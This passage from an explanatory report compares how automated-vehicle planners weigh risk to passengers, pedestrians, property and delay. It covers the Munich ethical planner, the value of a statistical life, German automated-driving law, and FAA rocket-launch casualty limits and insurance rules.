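so someone with *r* = 0.4 has 60% of the usual weight. The planner must keep *r* below 1, or it would give no weight at all to that person's share of the total. The 2022 formula lacks the division by *n*. In a scene with ten risks, it would let the planner lower this part of its score by endangering anyone whose *r* was above 0.1. Geisslinger recognises in the dissertation that a badly scaled term could make the car deliberately endanger people, and the division prevents it.

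The planner assigns responsibility, *r*, on three grounds. It works out where each road user could legally go and holds them responsible for a collision outside that area. It also gives drivers a small *r* whatever they do, because heavy vehicles bring more danger to the road than pedestrians do. A driver who hits someone from behind gets a higher *r*, because that driver had more options for avoiding the collision.

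Geisslinger and colleagues hope this will discourage people who know that automated cars will stop from stepping out in front of them. That would work only if pedestrians knew about the term and responded to it. Like a benchmark that ignores crashes that aren't the car's fault, a discount moves the objective away from social cost. It also relies on judgements that a car is badly placed to make. The researchers point out that a pedestrian who runs into the road may be fleeing an attacker, and the dissertation adds that a driver who seems reckless may be avoiding something the car can't detect. The researchers leave the values of *r* for later research.

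### Who sets the other weights?

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised this use of ethical principles in a commentary, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Kirchmair and Paulo object that the planner uses some of the principles out of context and that they directly conflict in certain situations. Geisslinger and colleagues don't seem to have published a direct reply.

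The dissertation combines the principles because they conflict. In some simulated scenes, the paths that different principles favoured were on average more than 10 metres apart after two seconds. A weighted sum can settle such conflicts, but somebody has to justify the weights.

The complaint about context is harder to answer, particularly for the worst-harm term. That term draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed giving priority to the worst-off as a principle for a society's basic institutions. Steering a vehicle is very different from designing institutions, and Rawls's proposal doesn't require a planner to ignore how likely a collision is.

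For the 2022 tests, the researchers gave every principle the same weight. Geisslinger later ran an online survey to find out how other people would weight them. Each of the nine questions asked participants to choose between two ways of spreading risk over two strangers. Among the 247 participants with usable responses, the average weights were 53.5% for total risk, 34.7% for the worst harm and 11.7% for equality.

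Some combination of the three principles reproduced all nine answers for 81% of participants, compared with about 7% for random answers. This suggests that the principles capture much of how people think about such choices. But most participants were men in their twenties, many of them German, and their preferred weights varied widely. Geisslinger calls the average a compromise rather than a consensus.

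### Two thousand simulated scenes

The researchers compared three planners in 2,000 scenes from CommonRoad, a public collection of driving problems. The standard planner ignored risk, the selfish one minimised only the risk to its own car, and the ethical one used the principles above, except responsibility. They looked first at the 100 highest risks that each planner produced for each group. Risks to third parties, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were much lower with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, and the risk to the planner's own car was about the same.

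The simulated crashes gave weaker support. In the 2022 tests, the total harm to third parties was similar for the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attributed this to inaccurate risk estimates and to the small number of crashes.

The dissertation repeated the comparison using the survey's weights and tested each principle separately. The table shows the total harm from crashes. A harm of 1 corresponds to one certain serious injury, so a total of 15 represents about 15 people seriously hurt or killed.

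| Planner | Own car | All third parties | Pedestrians and cyclists among them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Ethical | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Most of the improvement came from counting any risk at all. The selfish planner did 60% less harm to third parties than the standard one, because avoiding a collision protects both sides. It also did 56% less harm to pedestrians and cyclists, which is surprising because hitting them hardly endangers the car's passengers. The flaw in the harm curve may partly explain this, because it gives the passengers some risk in every collision. A planner with a more accurate estimate of its passengers' risk might protect pedestrians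 less.

Replacing the selfish planner with the ethical one cut harm to pedestrians and cyclists by another 56%. But total harm fell by only 2%, because harm to the car rose by 6% and harm to people in other vehicles rose by about a third, from 3.16 to 4.23. The ethical planner mostly redistributed harm, as its designers intended.

Minimising total risk alone did slightly better than the full combination, both in total and for third parties. The combination did better only for pedestrians and cyclists, by 0.08, a difference too small to mean much with so few crashes. Using the equality term alone protected pedestrians and cyclists best but led to 36% more harm overall than minimising total risk. Minimising only the worst harm was almost as bad as ignoring risk. These results give little reason to add the equality and worst-harm terms to a planner that already minimises total risk.

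Many of the scenes are deliberately dangerous. In a 2023 competition that used CommonRoad scenes, the winning planners solved 36% to 50% of them. The other road users follow fixed paths whatever the car does, so a vehicle behind may slowly drive into it when a real driver would brake. The researchers therefore couldn't test the responsibility term, which assumes that other people can also act to avoid a collision.

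### A cap on risk

The planner also has a limit called the maximum acceptable risk. If any paths stay within this limit, the planner chooses only among them, weighing their risk against progress and comfort. If every path exceeds it, the planner minimises the risk score and ignores progress and comfort. The next section examines this strict priority for safety above the limit.

Geisslinger gives the example of a car behind a slow scooter on a country road, with lorries coming the other way. Without a cap on risk, the planner overtakes because the time saved outweighs the risk. With a cap of 1 in 10 million, it stays behind the scooter, although nobody programmed a rule about overtaking. The cap works only if the planner looks far enough ahead. When it looked one second ahead instead of two, it couldn't assess the danger of overtaking properly.

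Across the 2,000 scenes, the cap reduced total harm much more than the choice between the ethical and selfish planners did:

| Maximum acceptable risk | Total harm with the ethical planner |
|---|---|
| No cap | 15.21 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14.13 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13.32 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12.00 |
| 1 in 1 million | 12.73 |

The best cap cut harm by 21%. The strictest cap did slightly worse, which Geisslinger suspects is because the traffic was scripted, since slowing down or stopping can cause a crash when nobody behind reacts. In these tests, the weight the planner gave to risk relative to progress had a larger effect than how it distributed risk.

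A car that routinely drove at any of these caps would be unsafe. About 204,000 people in the 2019 accounts died or had serious or worse injuries, over roughly 3.3 trillion miles of driving. At an average of 25 mph, that is about one person per billion two-second periods. A car that ran a risk of 1 in 100,000 in every such period would be more than 10,000 times as dangerous as that average. A cap can rule out the worst manoeuvres, but the planner still needs an objective that keeps reducing smaller risks.

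### How predictable the car is to others

Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that the Munich planner calculates every risk from the automated car's point of view. Suppose the car overtakes a slower vehicle through its blind spot and then cuts in. The car has its own plan and good data on the other vehicle, so it may calculate a low risk. But the other driver doesn't know the car is there and may be about to change lanes.

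The speed-change formula in the Munich planner by Geisslinger and colleagues assigns very different harm to a pedestrian and a car. Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that Geisslinger and colleagues account for none of the differences between the two sides of a collision. But the Munich planner doesn't estimate how uncertain other people are about what the car will do, and this estimate is the main thing Tolksdorf and colleagues add.

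Their planner calculates two risks for each encounter, one for the car and one for the other road user. It then minimises one of three quantities, together with any departure from the intended route and speed:

- egoistic: the car's own risk
- altruistic: the other road users' risk
- collective: half of each

They add up the risks at each moment along the path, rather than taking only the highest, and can give later risks less weight. In *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026), the same group explains how a planner can cover each vehicle with overlapping circles and assign a different severity to each pair of circles, so that a blow to the door can count for more than a blow to the rear. For the driving tests, they used a simpler severity estimate based on impact energy.

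The tests used 683 CommonRoad scenes, of which 547 were T-junctions, 71 were merges and 65 came from recordings of a US highway. The tests ran each scene seven times, once with the egoistic objective and three times each with the altruistic and collective objectives, at low, moderate and high uncertainty about the car's movements.

Compared with the egoistic objective, the collective one cut the risk to every other road user by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own risk by about 7.5% to 8.7%. Total risk under the collective objective was equal or lower in every comparison. The distance the car covered changed by less than 2%, so considering other people delayed it very little.

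The altruistic objective gave the worst total. Because it gave no weight to the danger to the car itself, it allowed large increases in that danger, often without making others much safer than the collective objective did. At the T-junctions, the car also covered less distance than it did under the egoistic objective and came closer on average to the nearest vehicle. A planner that gave no weight to its own passengers would therefore be a poor way to minimise harm.

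The collective objective could lead the car to speed up as well as slow down. In one merging scene, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, but slowed down and merged into a larger gap behind the next vehicle when they couldn't.

The researchers set those levels of uncertainty by hand, because models of how other people predict an automated car are still at an early stage. They also had to simplify how the severity of harm to the other side depends on speed, and they expect the two sides' risks to differ more with a better model. As in the Munich tests, the other vehicles didn't react. The percentages refer to a risk score that depends partly on how predictable the car is, so a 22% cut in risk may not mean 22% fewer injuries. The researchers also chose to give the car half the weight, and a different split would produce a different trade-off.

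### A limit on risk in place of a price

The planners described so far calculate a risk score for each path as they drive. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) instead uses the Munich formulas to train a planner by reinforcement learning. Its reward gives 25 points for arriving and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same values as in the *Ethics-Aware* objective in the previous section. A planner trained on these terms alone would therefore accept the same 62.5% chance of hitting a pedestrian, and a 71% chance of hitting a vehicle.

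Any caution beyond that must come from a separate constraint. While the software learns, it also accumulates a cost for risk, and this cost is supposed to stay below a limit. Training maximises

reward − λ × (risk cost − limit)

and raises λ for as long as the cost exceeds the limit. λ therefore acts as a price on risk, but engineers don't choose it. They choose the limit, and training looks for the price that achieves it.

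The cost combines the total-risk, equality and worst-harm terms in ethical mode, but includes only the risk to the automated car in selfish mode. Li and Okhrin trained the software on 1,300 scenes that Waymo, the robotaxi company, had recorded in six US cities, and tested it on 75 others. The table shows the average risks, and its first row gives results for a planner trained on the reward alone.

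| Limit on risk cost | Mode | Risk to others | Risk to own car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| 1.0 | Selfish | 0.119 | 0.025 |
| 1.0 | Ethical | 0.099 | 0.031 |
| 0.75 | Selfish | 0.157 | 0.044 |
| 0.75 | Ethical | 0.088 | 0.031 |
| 0.6 | Selfish | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| 0.6 | Ethical | 0.071 | 0.029 |

At the strictest limit, the ethical mode reduced the risk to others by 82% compared with the standard planner and by 28% compared with the selfish mode. The selfish mode also reduced that risk by 60% or more, much as it had in Munich.

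The ethical mode was also safer than the selfish mode for the car's own passengers at the two stricter limits, but not at the loosest. Li and Okhrin conclude that cooperative driving benefits everyone. The result may also reflect uneven training, because a perfectly trained selfish planner should be at least as good at protecting its own passengers. Risks varied between scenes by about as much as their averages, so with only 75 scenes the smaller differences could be due to chance.

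In one scene, the standard planner tried to overtake a cyclist on a two-way road while the opposite lane was full of traffic, and left very little space. The planner in ethical mode stayed behind the cyclist.

The constraint depended on other parts of the method to work. When Li and Okhrin instead put the ethical cost into the reward as an ordinary penalty, the risk to others was 0.158, twice as high as with the constraint at its strictest. The risk was about as high, at 0.165, when they kept the constraint but stopped replaying dangerous moments during training. Nearly every moment of ordinary driving has a risk close to zero, so the software learns little about danger unless training repeats the rare exceptions. Without a memory of what other road users had just been doing, the risk rose to 0.213.

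Setting a limit may be easier to explain to the public than choosing a price, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Li and Okhrin tried three limits, none of them derived from the cost of injuries. They also chose the weights inside the risk cost themselves, and those weights treat all road users equally. They note that an extra weight on harm to pedestrians and cyclists would protect these groups further. That seems a better way to protect vulnerable people than an equality term, because the planner couldn't improve its score by making somebody else less safe.

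### People the car hasn't detected

All three planners calculate risks only for road users that the car has detected. On the street with parked cars, nobody is visible until someone steps out, so these planners would calculate no pedestrian risk and have no reason to slow down, even though the full social cost requires it.

Engineers could include people who might be hidden from view, each with a small probability of stepping out. The speed-change formula, the harm formula and the total-risk term would work for them unchanged, but the worst-harm term would not, because it ignores probability. It would count a person who steps out on one pass in ten million the same as one already in the road, and the car might slow to a crawl beside every parked van.

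The predictions for visible people also need to improve. Tolksdorf and colleagues used the same neural network as Geisslinger and found that it often predicted physically impossible movements and was too confident, especially about the first moments. In those cases, they switched to a simpler model. The dissertation describes an error in the other planner, whose probability distributions can extend past the edge of the road, so it underestimates the chance of collisions on the road. It also leaves out errors in the car's sensors and in its estimate of its own position. Li and Okhrin assume accurate sensors, and they predict the movements of pedestrians and cyclists by adding random noise to the paths they actually took, which a real car can't know in advance.

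Tests in real traffic would expose some of these errors. The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023) announced plans to try the Munich planner on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR. Because real pedestrians and drivers react to a car, researchers could also use such tests to examine the responsibility term, which they could not do with the scripted scenes.

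## Should an objective put a price on life or give life strict priority?

Even when a planner can estimate how badly each path might hurt each person, engineers have to decide how to weigh that harm against property damage and delay. They can put a price on every outcome and add the prices up, so that a large enough saving of property or time outweighs a small risk to a person. Or they can give life strict priority, so that no saving of property or time makes up for any added danger to life. Transport economists use prices, while German law ranks life first, at least once harm has become unavoidable. Engineers often combine the two approaches.

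### Everything in money

Knox and colleagues suggest that researchers may set weights by trial and error because they have no principled way to compare items measured in different units. They propose an objective measured in money, which would estimate how each trip changes the expected net profit of everyone affected, including passengers, other road users, the company and the public. Outcomes without a market price would be valued at what people are willing to pay for them, as the VSL already does for small risks of death. The planner could then add everything up without weights. The judgements behind the weights would move into the prices, where other people could check them against outside evidence.

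Knox and colleagues didn't build such an objective and knew of none in use for driving. A rough version shows how it would differ from the published rewards. Suppose a five-mile taxi trip is worth $10 to the people involved after running costs. Suppose also that a crash costs $59,000, which is the full social cost of US crashes in 2019 divided by the number of vehicles damaged. If parking scores 0, driving and parking tie at a crash rate of

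p = $10 ÷ ($10 + $59,000) = 1 in 5,900 trips

This objective would keep the car parked if it crashed once every 29,500 miles. That is about five times as often as US drivers, who covered about 143,000 miles for each damaged vehicle. The strictest of the nine objectives that Knox and colleagues tested would have accepted a crash every kilometre.

Prices are also easier to challenge than penalties measured in points. If a company values a death at $2 million, a critic can point out that the US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million, but the critic has nothing to compare a penalty of 15 points with.

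The best argument for a single price is that using several prices leads to more deaths for the same total delay. Suppose a planner accepts up to $50 million of delay to prevent a death on one street but only $2 million on another. Driving slightly faster on the first street would save $50 million of delay for each extra death. Adding that much delay by driving more slowly on the second street would prevent 25 deaths. Total delay would be unchanged, and 24 fewer people would die.

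Some evidence suggests that people choose as if they had a single scale of value. FleetOwner's *The toughest question facing self-driving vehicles* (2017) reports a virtual-reality experiment at the University of Osnabrück in which 105 people steered towards one of two obstacles. Assigning one value to each human, animal or object explained their choices well. But engineers shouldn't simply copy those values, because the choices depended on how long participants had to decide. When they had more time, they sacrificed adult men in 80% of cases, and this tendency disappeared when they had to hurry.

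Death may be one of the easier outcomes to price. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi service that always stops exactly halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. An objective that rewards each metre of progress scores them equally, but most people would much prefer the second service. The value of being dropped off somewhere depends on what the passenger can do there, and the car seldom has that information. Breaking the law is also hard to price, because the penalties include fines, time in court and perhaps prison, and none of them measures the cost to other people. The fear a passenger feels when the car brakes late has no obvious price either.

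### Three objections to pricing death

Willingness to pay depends on income. If people in a rich suburb would each pay $2,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, and people in a poor district would pay $500, their VSLs are $20 million and $5 million. In the earlier choice between a $20,000 scrape and a risk to a pedestrian, a planner using local values would accept the scrape once the pedestrian's chance of death passed 0.1% in the suburb, but only once it passed 0.4% in the poor district.

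Using one value for everyone solves this problem within a country, and the US Department of Transportation already does so. A car's caution takes time from its passengers and nothing from the pedestrian, so there is little force here in the objection, sometimes raised, that a single value makes the poor pay for more safety than they would choose. But a uniform value is no longer just a measure of what people would pay, because it combines an average of what people pay with a political decision to count everyone's safety equally.

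A second objection concerns consent. Someone who would accept $142 for a 1 in 100,000 risk of death has not agreed to die for $14.2 million, and most people would refuse any sum. The pedestrian hasn't agreed to the small risk either. Defenders of pricing can reply that a planner nearly always deals in small risks, and that most people sometimes walk and sometimes ride, so they get the rule's benefits as well as its dangers. This reply is weak for someone who never uses a car, and it doesn't cover the rare emergency in which death is likely.

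Adding up costs also ignores who bears them. At the official US values, a death counts as much as 651,000 hours of delay, or about 74 years. The sum is the same whether one person loses those 74 years or 2.3 billion people each lose a second. Many people think no number of one-second delays could justify a death, but anyone who accepts ordinary traffic accepts something close to this trade, because lower speeds everywhere would save lives while causing many small delays. The objection is stronger for people such as cyclists, who repeatedly bear the risk for others' convenience, but an objective can give their injuries extra weight and still use prices.

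### The German ranking

Germany's transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, a panel of 14 people that included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car-industry executives and a bishop. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), sets out 20 ethical rules for automated driving. Rule 7 says that in unavoidable hazardous situations "the protection of human life enjoys top priority". A car must accept damage to property or harm to animals if that prevents injury to a person. When nobody is in danger, the commission would generally put highly developed animals ahead of property because such animals can suffer.

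The commission had doubts about its rule because damage to property, such as an oil spill from a road tanker or a power cut across a city, could go on to hurt people. It kept the rule because engineers could implement it and it would probably prevent the most harm in most cases.

Parliament turned much of this into law in 2021 by adding section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. According to the translation by Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, a car that drives itself must have an accident-avoidance system that

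- avoids and reduces harm
- considers the importance of each legal interest when it can't avoid harming one or another, "with the protection of human life having the highest priority"
- gives no further weight to personal characteristics when it can't avoid harming one life or another.

Legal interests are things the law protects, such as life, health and property. A 2022 decree added that when a car can save its occupants only by endangering people outside, it must not rank those people's protection below the occupants'. The selfish planners in the previous section would break this rule.

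The wording of section 1e quoted here dates from 2021. The Bundesrat's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) records that the upper house consented in May 2026 to a further amendment of the Road Traffic Act. According to the federal vehicle authority, KBA (2026), the draft also dealt with automated driving.

Kirchmair thinks the statute is too vague for software. Manufacturers that follow its few specific rules can still program very different behaviour under the general duty to reduce harm. Kirchmair argues that if the law is to direct a computer, "we have to put numbers in the law".

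### How engineers program a ranking

A planner can treat a goal as a cost or as a constraint. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, explain the difference with a car that follows a path while steering smoothly:

cost = C₁ × (sum of squared distances from the path) + C₂ × (sum of changes in steering angle)

Raising C₂ makes the steering gentler but lets the car stray further, so the planner can trade one goal against the other. A constraint instead removes options. If the planner may choose only paths that hit nobody, no gain in smoothness can justify a collision. Gerdes and Thornton compare costs to consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and constraints to deontology, which judges them by rules.

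An engineer might try to imitate a constraint by giving collisions an enormous weight. Gerdes and Thornton warn that when weights differ by orders of magnitude, the calculation can become unstable and the car may make abrupt or extreme movements. If a collision counts a billion times as much as a jerk of the wheel, a one-in-a-billion change in the collision's estimated probability matters as much as the jerk. Pricing has this problem too, since a death priced at $14.2 million counts about 1.5 billion times as much as one second of an average vehicle's time.

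Constraints have the opposite weakness, because sometimes no path satisfies them all. Gerdes and Thornton simulated a car that finds an obstacle blocking its lane. If both lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car stops and stays there, which makes the blockage longer for everyone behind. If the boundaries are softer, it passes on the left where overtaking is allowed and the road is clear, or uses the shoulder. They therefore suggest treating collisions as constraints and traffic laws as costs, which is roughly how people drive. Under the stricter German act, a car that could continue only by breaking traffic law must stop in as safe a place as possible and propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who decides whether to allow it.

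When a collision is unavoidable, the planner has to break some constraint. Engineers prepare for this with soft constraints, which hold whenever they can and otherwise turn into very high costs. Gerdes and Thornton would rank those costs so that the car avoids hitting, in order:

1. pedestrians and cyclists
2. other vehicles
3. anything else.

This ranking requires the car only to recognise what is in front of it, not to predict injuries. But the type of object is a poor guide to harm. The ranking would send a car head-on into another vehicle at speed to avoid nudging a cyclist at walking pace. Gerdes and Thornton concede that their rules won't always minimise the cost to society, but they think people might accept that in return for cars that clearly respect human life. In 2016 they also considered a single cost function infeasible because the car would know too little. Planners have since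 estimated harm to each person in simulation, although the inputs are still uncertain.

Lexicographic optimisation enforces a ranking exactly, much as a dictionary orders words by the first letter, then the second and so on. The planner finds the lowest achievable score on the top item and discards every path that does worse. It then compares the remaining paths on the next item, and continues until one is left. A rulebook extends the idea to many rules. Engineers write a formula for how badly a path breaks each rule, then rank the rules, some of which may share a rank.

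Suppose a lorry sheds its load in front of an automated car. The car can swerve into a shop front, brake and hit a crate, or squeeze past a cyclist. The table uses the 2019 crash costs and assumes that nothing else can happen. To avoid double counting, the cost of the minor injury excludes property loss.

| Path | Chance of a death | Chance of a minor injury | Expected property loss | Expected full social cost |
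|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into the shop front | 0 | 0 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Into the crate | 0 | 1% | $10,000 | $10,508 |
| Past the cyclist | 0.2% | 0 | $6 | $22,517 |

An objective that counts only property damage sends the car past the cyclist, while one that counts the full social cost selects the crate. An objective that ranks death first, injury second and property third rules out the cyclist's path because of the risk of death, then the crate because of the risk of injury, and so selects the shop front.

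Following the ranking costs an extra $290,000 to remove a 1% chance of a minor injury. That implies a value of at least $29 million for the injury, about twice the official value of a life. Under a ranking that gave strict priority only to preventing death and put a price on all other harm, the vehicle would hit the crate. The German statute gives its highest priority to life, so it may allow that choice, but the commission's rule 7 covers any personal injury and supports hitting the shop front.

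### What a literal ranking would forbid

All driving carries some risk of death. In 2019, there was roughly one traffic death for every 18 million five-mile trips in the United States. A planner that gave strict priority to minimizing the risk of death would never leave, because staying parked is safer. If it also accounted for the chance that the passenger would drive instead, it might make the trip, but it would choose whichever speed carried the least risk, however long the trip took.

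If life had strict priority, lower-ranked objectives such as time and comfort would hardly ever affect the planner's choice, because two paths almost never carry exactly the same risk. The planner would accept an hour's delay to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of death. At the current VSL, removing that chance is worth 1.4 cents, or about a second and a half of an average vehicle's time.

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving gives life priority only in hazards that nobody could avoid, so an objective needs another principle for the rest of the journey. The Commission accepts unavoidable residual risks if automated driving does less harm than human driving overall. When discussing whether people may overrule the machine, it states, "There is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom."

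### A cap on risk is also a price

One way to make strict priority workable is to apply it only when the risk exceeds a threshold, as the Munich planner does with its cap.

A cap seems to avoid pricing life, but it implies a price wherever it decides how fast the car goes. Take the earlier street with parked cars, where an adult steps out on one pass in ten million. Suppose the chance of killing someone must not exceed 1 in a billion per pass. If someone does step out, the chance of death can then be at most 1%, which permits about 40 km/h. Driving 1 km/h faster would save 0.21 cents of time and add about 2.5 deaths per ten billion passes:

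implied price of a death = time saved ÷ added chance of death = $0.0021 ÷ (2.5 ÷ 10 billion) ≈ $8 million

The planner rejects that trade but accepts slightly better ones, so the car drives as if a death cost about $8 million, even if nobody wrote that figure down.

| Cap on the chance of a death per pass | Highest speed | Implied price, one average vehicle | Implied price, four more vehicles waiting behind |
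|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 40 km/h | $8 million | $41 million |
| 1 in 10 billion | 33 km/h | $52 million | $260 million |

These figures are somewhat too high as prices for death alone, because slowing down also prevents nonfatal injuries. A more serious problem is that one cap implies different prices in different traffic. The price is close to zero for an empty car with nobody behind it. The car drives at 40 km/h and puts people at risk, although almost nobody gains from the speed. A single price would save more lives for the same total delay, by the argument about the two streets.

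A cap is still useful alongside a price. It limits how much danger the car may impose on any one person, however much other people gain, and it offers some protection if an engineer sets the price too low.

### Priority only in an emergency

The German approach applies the ranking only when harm has become unavoidable. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) describes a planner that makes a similar distinction. Ordinarily, the planner optimizes for performance and efficiency. The car must not endanger its passengers, endanger other road users or break traffic rules. If every available action would violate at least one of these requirements, a separate ethical model takes over.

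A switch of this kind comes too late for many crashes, because by the time the ranking applies, there is almost nothing left to choose. On the street with parked cars, a car travelling at 50 km/h hits the person at 48 km/h even if it brakes as soon as it can. The outcome depends mostly on the speed, which the planner chose when the chance of a crash was one in ten million. The German statute covers that choice by requiring the car to obey traffic rules, including speed limits, and by imposing a general duty to avoid and reduce harm. Neither requirement specifies how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth.

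In an emergency, putting a price on life and giving it strict priority usually lead to the same choice. At $14.2 million a life, a 1% chance of death counts as much as $142,000 of property damage, which is more than most parked vehicles are worth. Under either method, an automated vehicle would usually hit a parked vehicle rather than expose someone to that risk. The two methods lead to different choices when the risk to people is tiny or the property damage is enormous.

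The second case is more troubling for pricing. Taken literally, a price of $14.2 million means that a car should kill a pedestrian to prevent $15 million of damage. Supporters of pricing don't have to accept this, because the VSL measures what people would pay to avoid small risks and isn't meant for near-certain death. They can use prices for ordinary driving and still rule out killing someone to save property. This combination seems better than either method alone. The oil tanker and the power grid remain hard cases, but mainly because that damage could also hurt people, and a planner should count those injuries if it can predict them.

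### When people are on both sides

Ranking people above property doesn't help a vehicle choose when every path endangers somebody. The German commission forbids distinctions based on age, sex or physical condition, and it also forbids offsetting one victim against another. Yet it says general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It compares this with vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk but harms a few people who can't be identified in advance. If a program lowers every road user's risk equally, it was also in the victims' interest before the accident.

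The commission could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in danger and it can save only some of them. The act doesn't settle the matter either because, as Kirchmair points out, it neither forbids weighing numbers of victims nor requires a car to save as many people as possible. Kirchmair argues that much of the German debate draws on a misleading case, the shooting down of a hijacked airliner, where the passengers' deaths are practically certain. A car usually compares probabilities of harm, which makes adding them up easier to defend.

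A plain sum conflicts with the commission's rule that people who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who had no part in it. If a car could save two passengers by mounting the pavement and killing one bystander, the sum would favour doing so. An engineer who agreed with the commission would need to add a constraint against this or give bystanders a higher weight.

Evans and colleagues reject adding people's risks together. In their model, each person has a claim not to be hurt that is stronger the worse the likely injury, and the car compares these claims one person at a time. Suppose one path gives a single pedestrian a 40% chance of serious injury, and another gives each of five pedestrians a 30% chance. If the car protects whoever has the strongest claim, it takes the second path, because nobody there faces more than 30%. On average, it then seriously injures 1.5 people instead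 of 0.4, and with twenty pedestrians on that path the average would be six. Refusing to add claims prevents trivial gains to many people from outweighing serious harm to one, but it is hard to defend when the others face almost the same injury.

The model also gives each person a valence, an extra weight that reflects how the public thinks the car should treat people of that kind. Evans and colleagues leave the criteria open. They mention age and occupation as possibilities, but recognise that the German commission's rules would exclude most such criteria. Categories such as pedestrian and cyclist would probably still be allowed.

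Even a weight based purely on injury risk can have bad effects. Gerdes and Thornton recount an example from the engineer Noah Goodall, in which a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists hits the one wearing a helmet because that rider is more likely to survive. If cars did this systematically, they would discourage people from wearing helmets. Evans and colleagues add that choosing the rider without a helmet would look like a punishment. It may be best for cars to ignore helmets, even though this makes the estimate of harm less accurate.

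Finally, designers choose what Evans and colleagues call a moral profile, which sets how far the car protects its passengers. One profile favours the person outside with the highest valence unless the passengers' risk is severe, and another favours the passengers unless that person's risk is severe. A risk usually counts as severe at a 10% chance of a serious or worse injury, which for a pedestrian corresponds to a change of speed of about 25 km/h. Under the first profile, a passenger with a 9% chance of such an injury would therefore get no protection, while one with an 11% chance would come before everyone outside the car.

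## How do railways, drones and rocket launches set deaths against money?

Regulators of rocket launches, railways and drones also have to weigh deaths against money, and they publish the numbers they use, unlike most designers of driving objectives. US launch rules and international drone guidelines set limits on risk. British rail regulators put a price on preventing a death, but often require companies to spend more than that price would justify.

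### A casualty limit for every launch

A rocket that fails in flight can drop debris on people far from the launch site. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses US launches, therefore limits the number of casualties each launch may be expected to cause. A casualty is a death or a serious injury. Under the rules in force in August 2026, in eCFR's *Safety Requirements* (eCFR is the US government's online edition of its regulations), an operator may launch only if

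- expected casualties among the public are at most 0.0001, or one per 10,000 such launches
- no member of the public faces more than a 1 in a million chance of becoming a casualty
- the chance of dangerous debris hitting an aircraft is at most 1 in a million.

People working at neighbouring launch sites have looser limits, of 0.0002 expected casualties in total and 1 in 100,000 for any one person.

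For a single type of failure, the calculation is roughly

expected casualties = chance that debris falls on an inhabited area × area the debris would strike × people per unit of area

Suppose a rocket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking up above a 1,000 km² stretch of coast where 50 people live on each square kilometre. The debris would injure anyone within a combined area of 0.001 km². Expected casualties are then 1/1,000 × 0.001 × 50 = 0.00005, half the limit. With 200 people per square kilometre they would be 0.0002, and the operator couldn't launch. Each resident's risk would still be only 1 in a billion, so the launch would break only the limit on total casualties. A real analysis adds up the risks from many such failures and includes toxic gas and blast waves.

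The value of the launch doesn't enter the calculation. If waiting for a different wind would cut expected casualties from 0.0002 to 0.0001 but cost $1 million, the operator has to wait, which amounts to spending $10 billion per casualty prevented. An operator that priced each casualty at the current VSL of $14.2 million would value the same reduction at $1,420, so it would launch without waiting.

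The rules also cover a decision that a machine may have to make in flight. Many rockets carry a system that can end the flight, usually by destroying the rocket or shutting down its engines. The system must end the flight if the rocket crosses a safety limit set before launch, however expensive the rocket and its cargo are. But operators must design those limits to avoid ending a flight when stopping it would put the public at more risk than letting it continue.

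The FAA limits the chance of disabling a critical asset, such as one that matters to national security, to 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10,000 for a critical payload. It sets no such limit for ordinary property and instead deals with damage through insurance.

### Why insurance can't replace the limit

Operators must also insure against harm to third parties, a group that excludes crew members and paying passengers. The insurance must cover losses up to an amount based on the FAA's "maximum probable loss". eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities* defines this as the largest loss from injury and property damage that is reasonably expected. A loss to third parties counts if its probability is at least 1 in 10 million.

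This measure depends on how large a disaster could be, while expected casualties also depend on how likely it is. The two invented launches below show the difference. Each casualty is valued at $3 million, and there is no property damage. Launch B is also assumed to meet a separate FAA rule on accidents with severe consequences.

| | Launch A | Launch B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 million |
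| Casualties if it happens | 1 | 100 |
| Expected casualties | 0.001 | 0.00005 |
| Within the casualty limit? | No | Yes |
| Maximum probable loss | $3 million | $300 million |

If insurance were the only requirement, the operator of launch A would need very little cover. The expected payout is $3,000, so even a premium that fully reflected the risk would give the operator almost no reason to reduce that risk.

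The FAA already uses the $3 million value, and an advisory committee, SpARC, recommended keeping it. It is about a fifth of the current VSL, although some casualties are injuries rather than deaths. The committee also recommended counting only losses with a probability of at least 1 in 1 million. Under that rule, Launch B would need no insurance for its 100 possible casualties, but they would still count towards the casualty limit.

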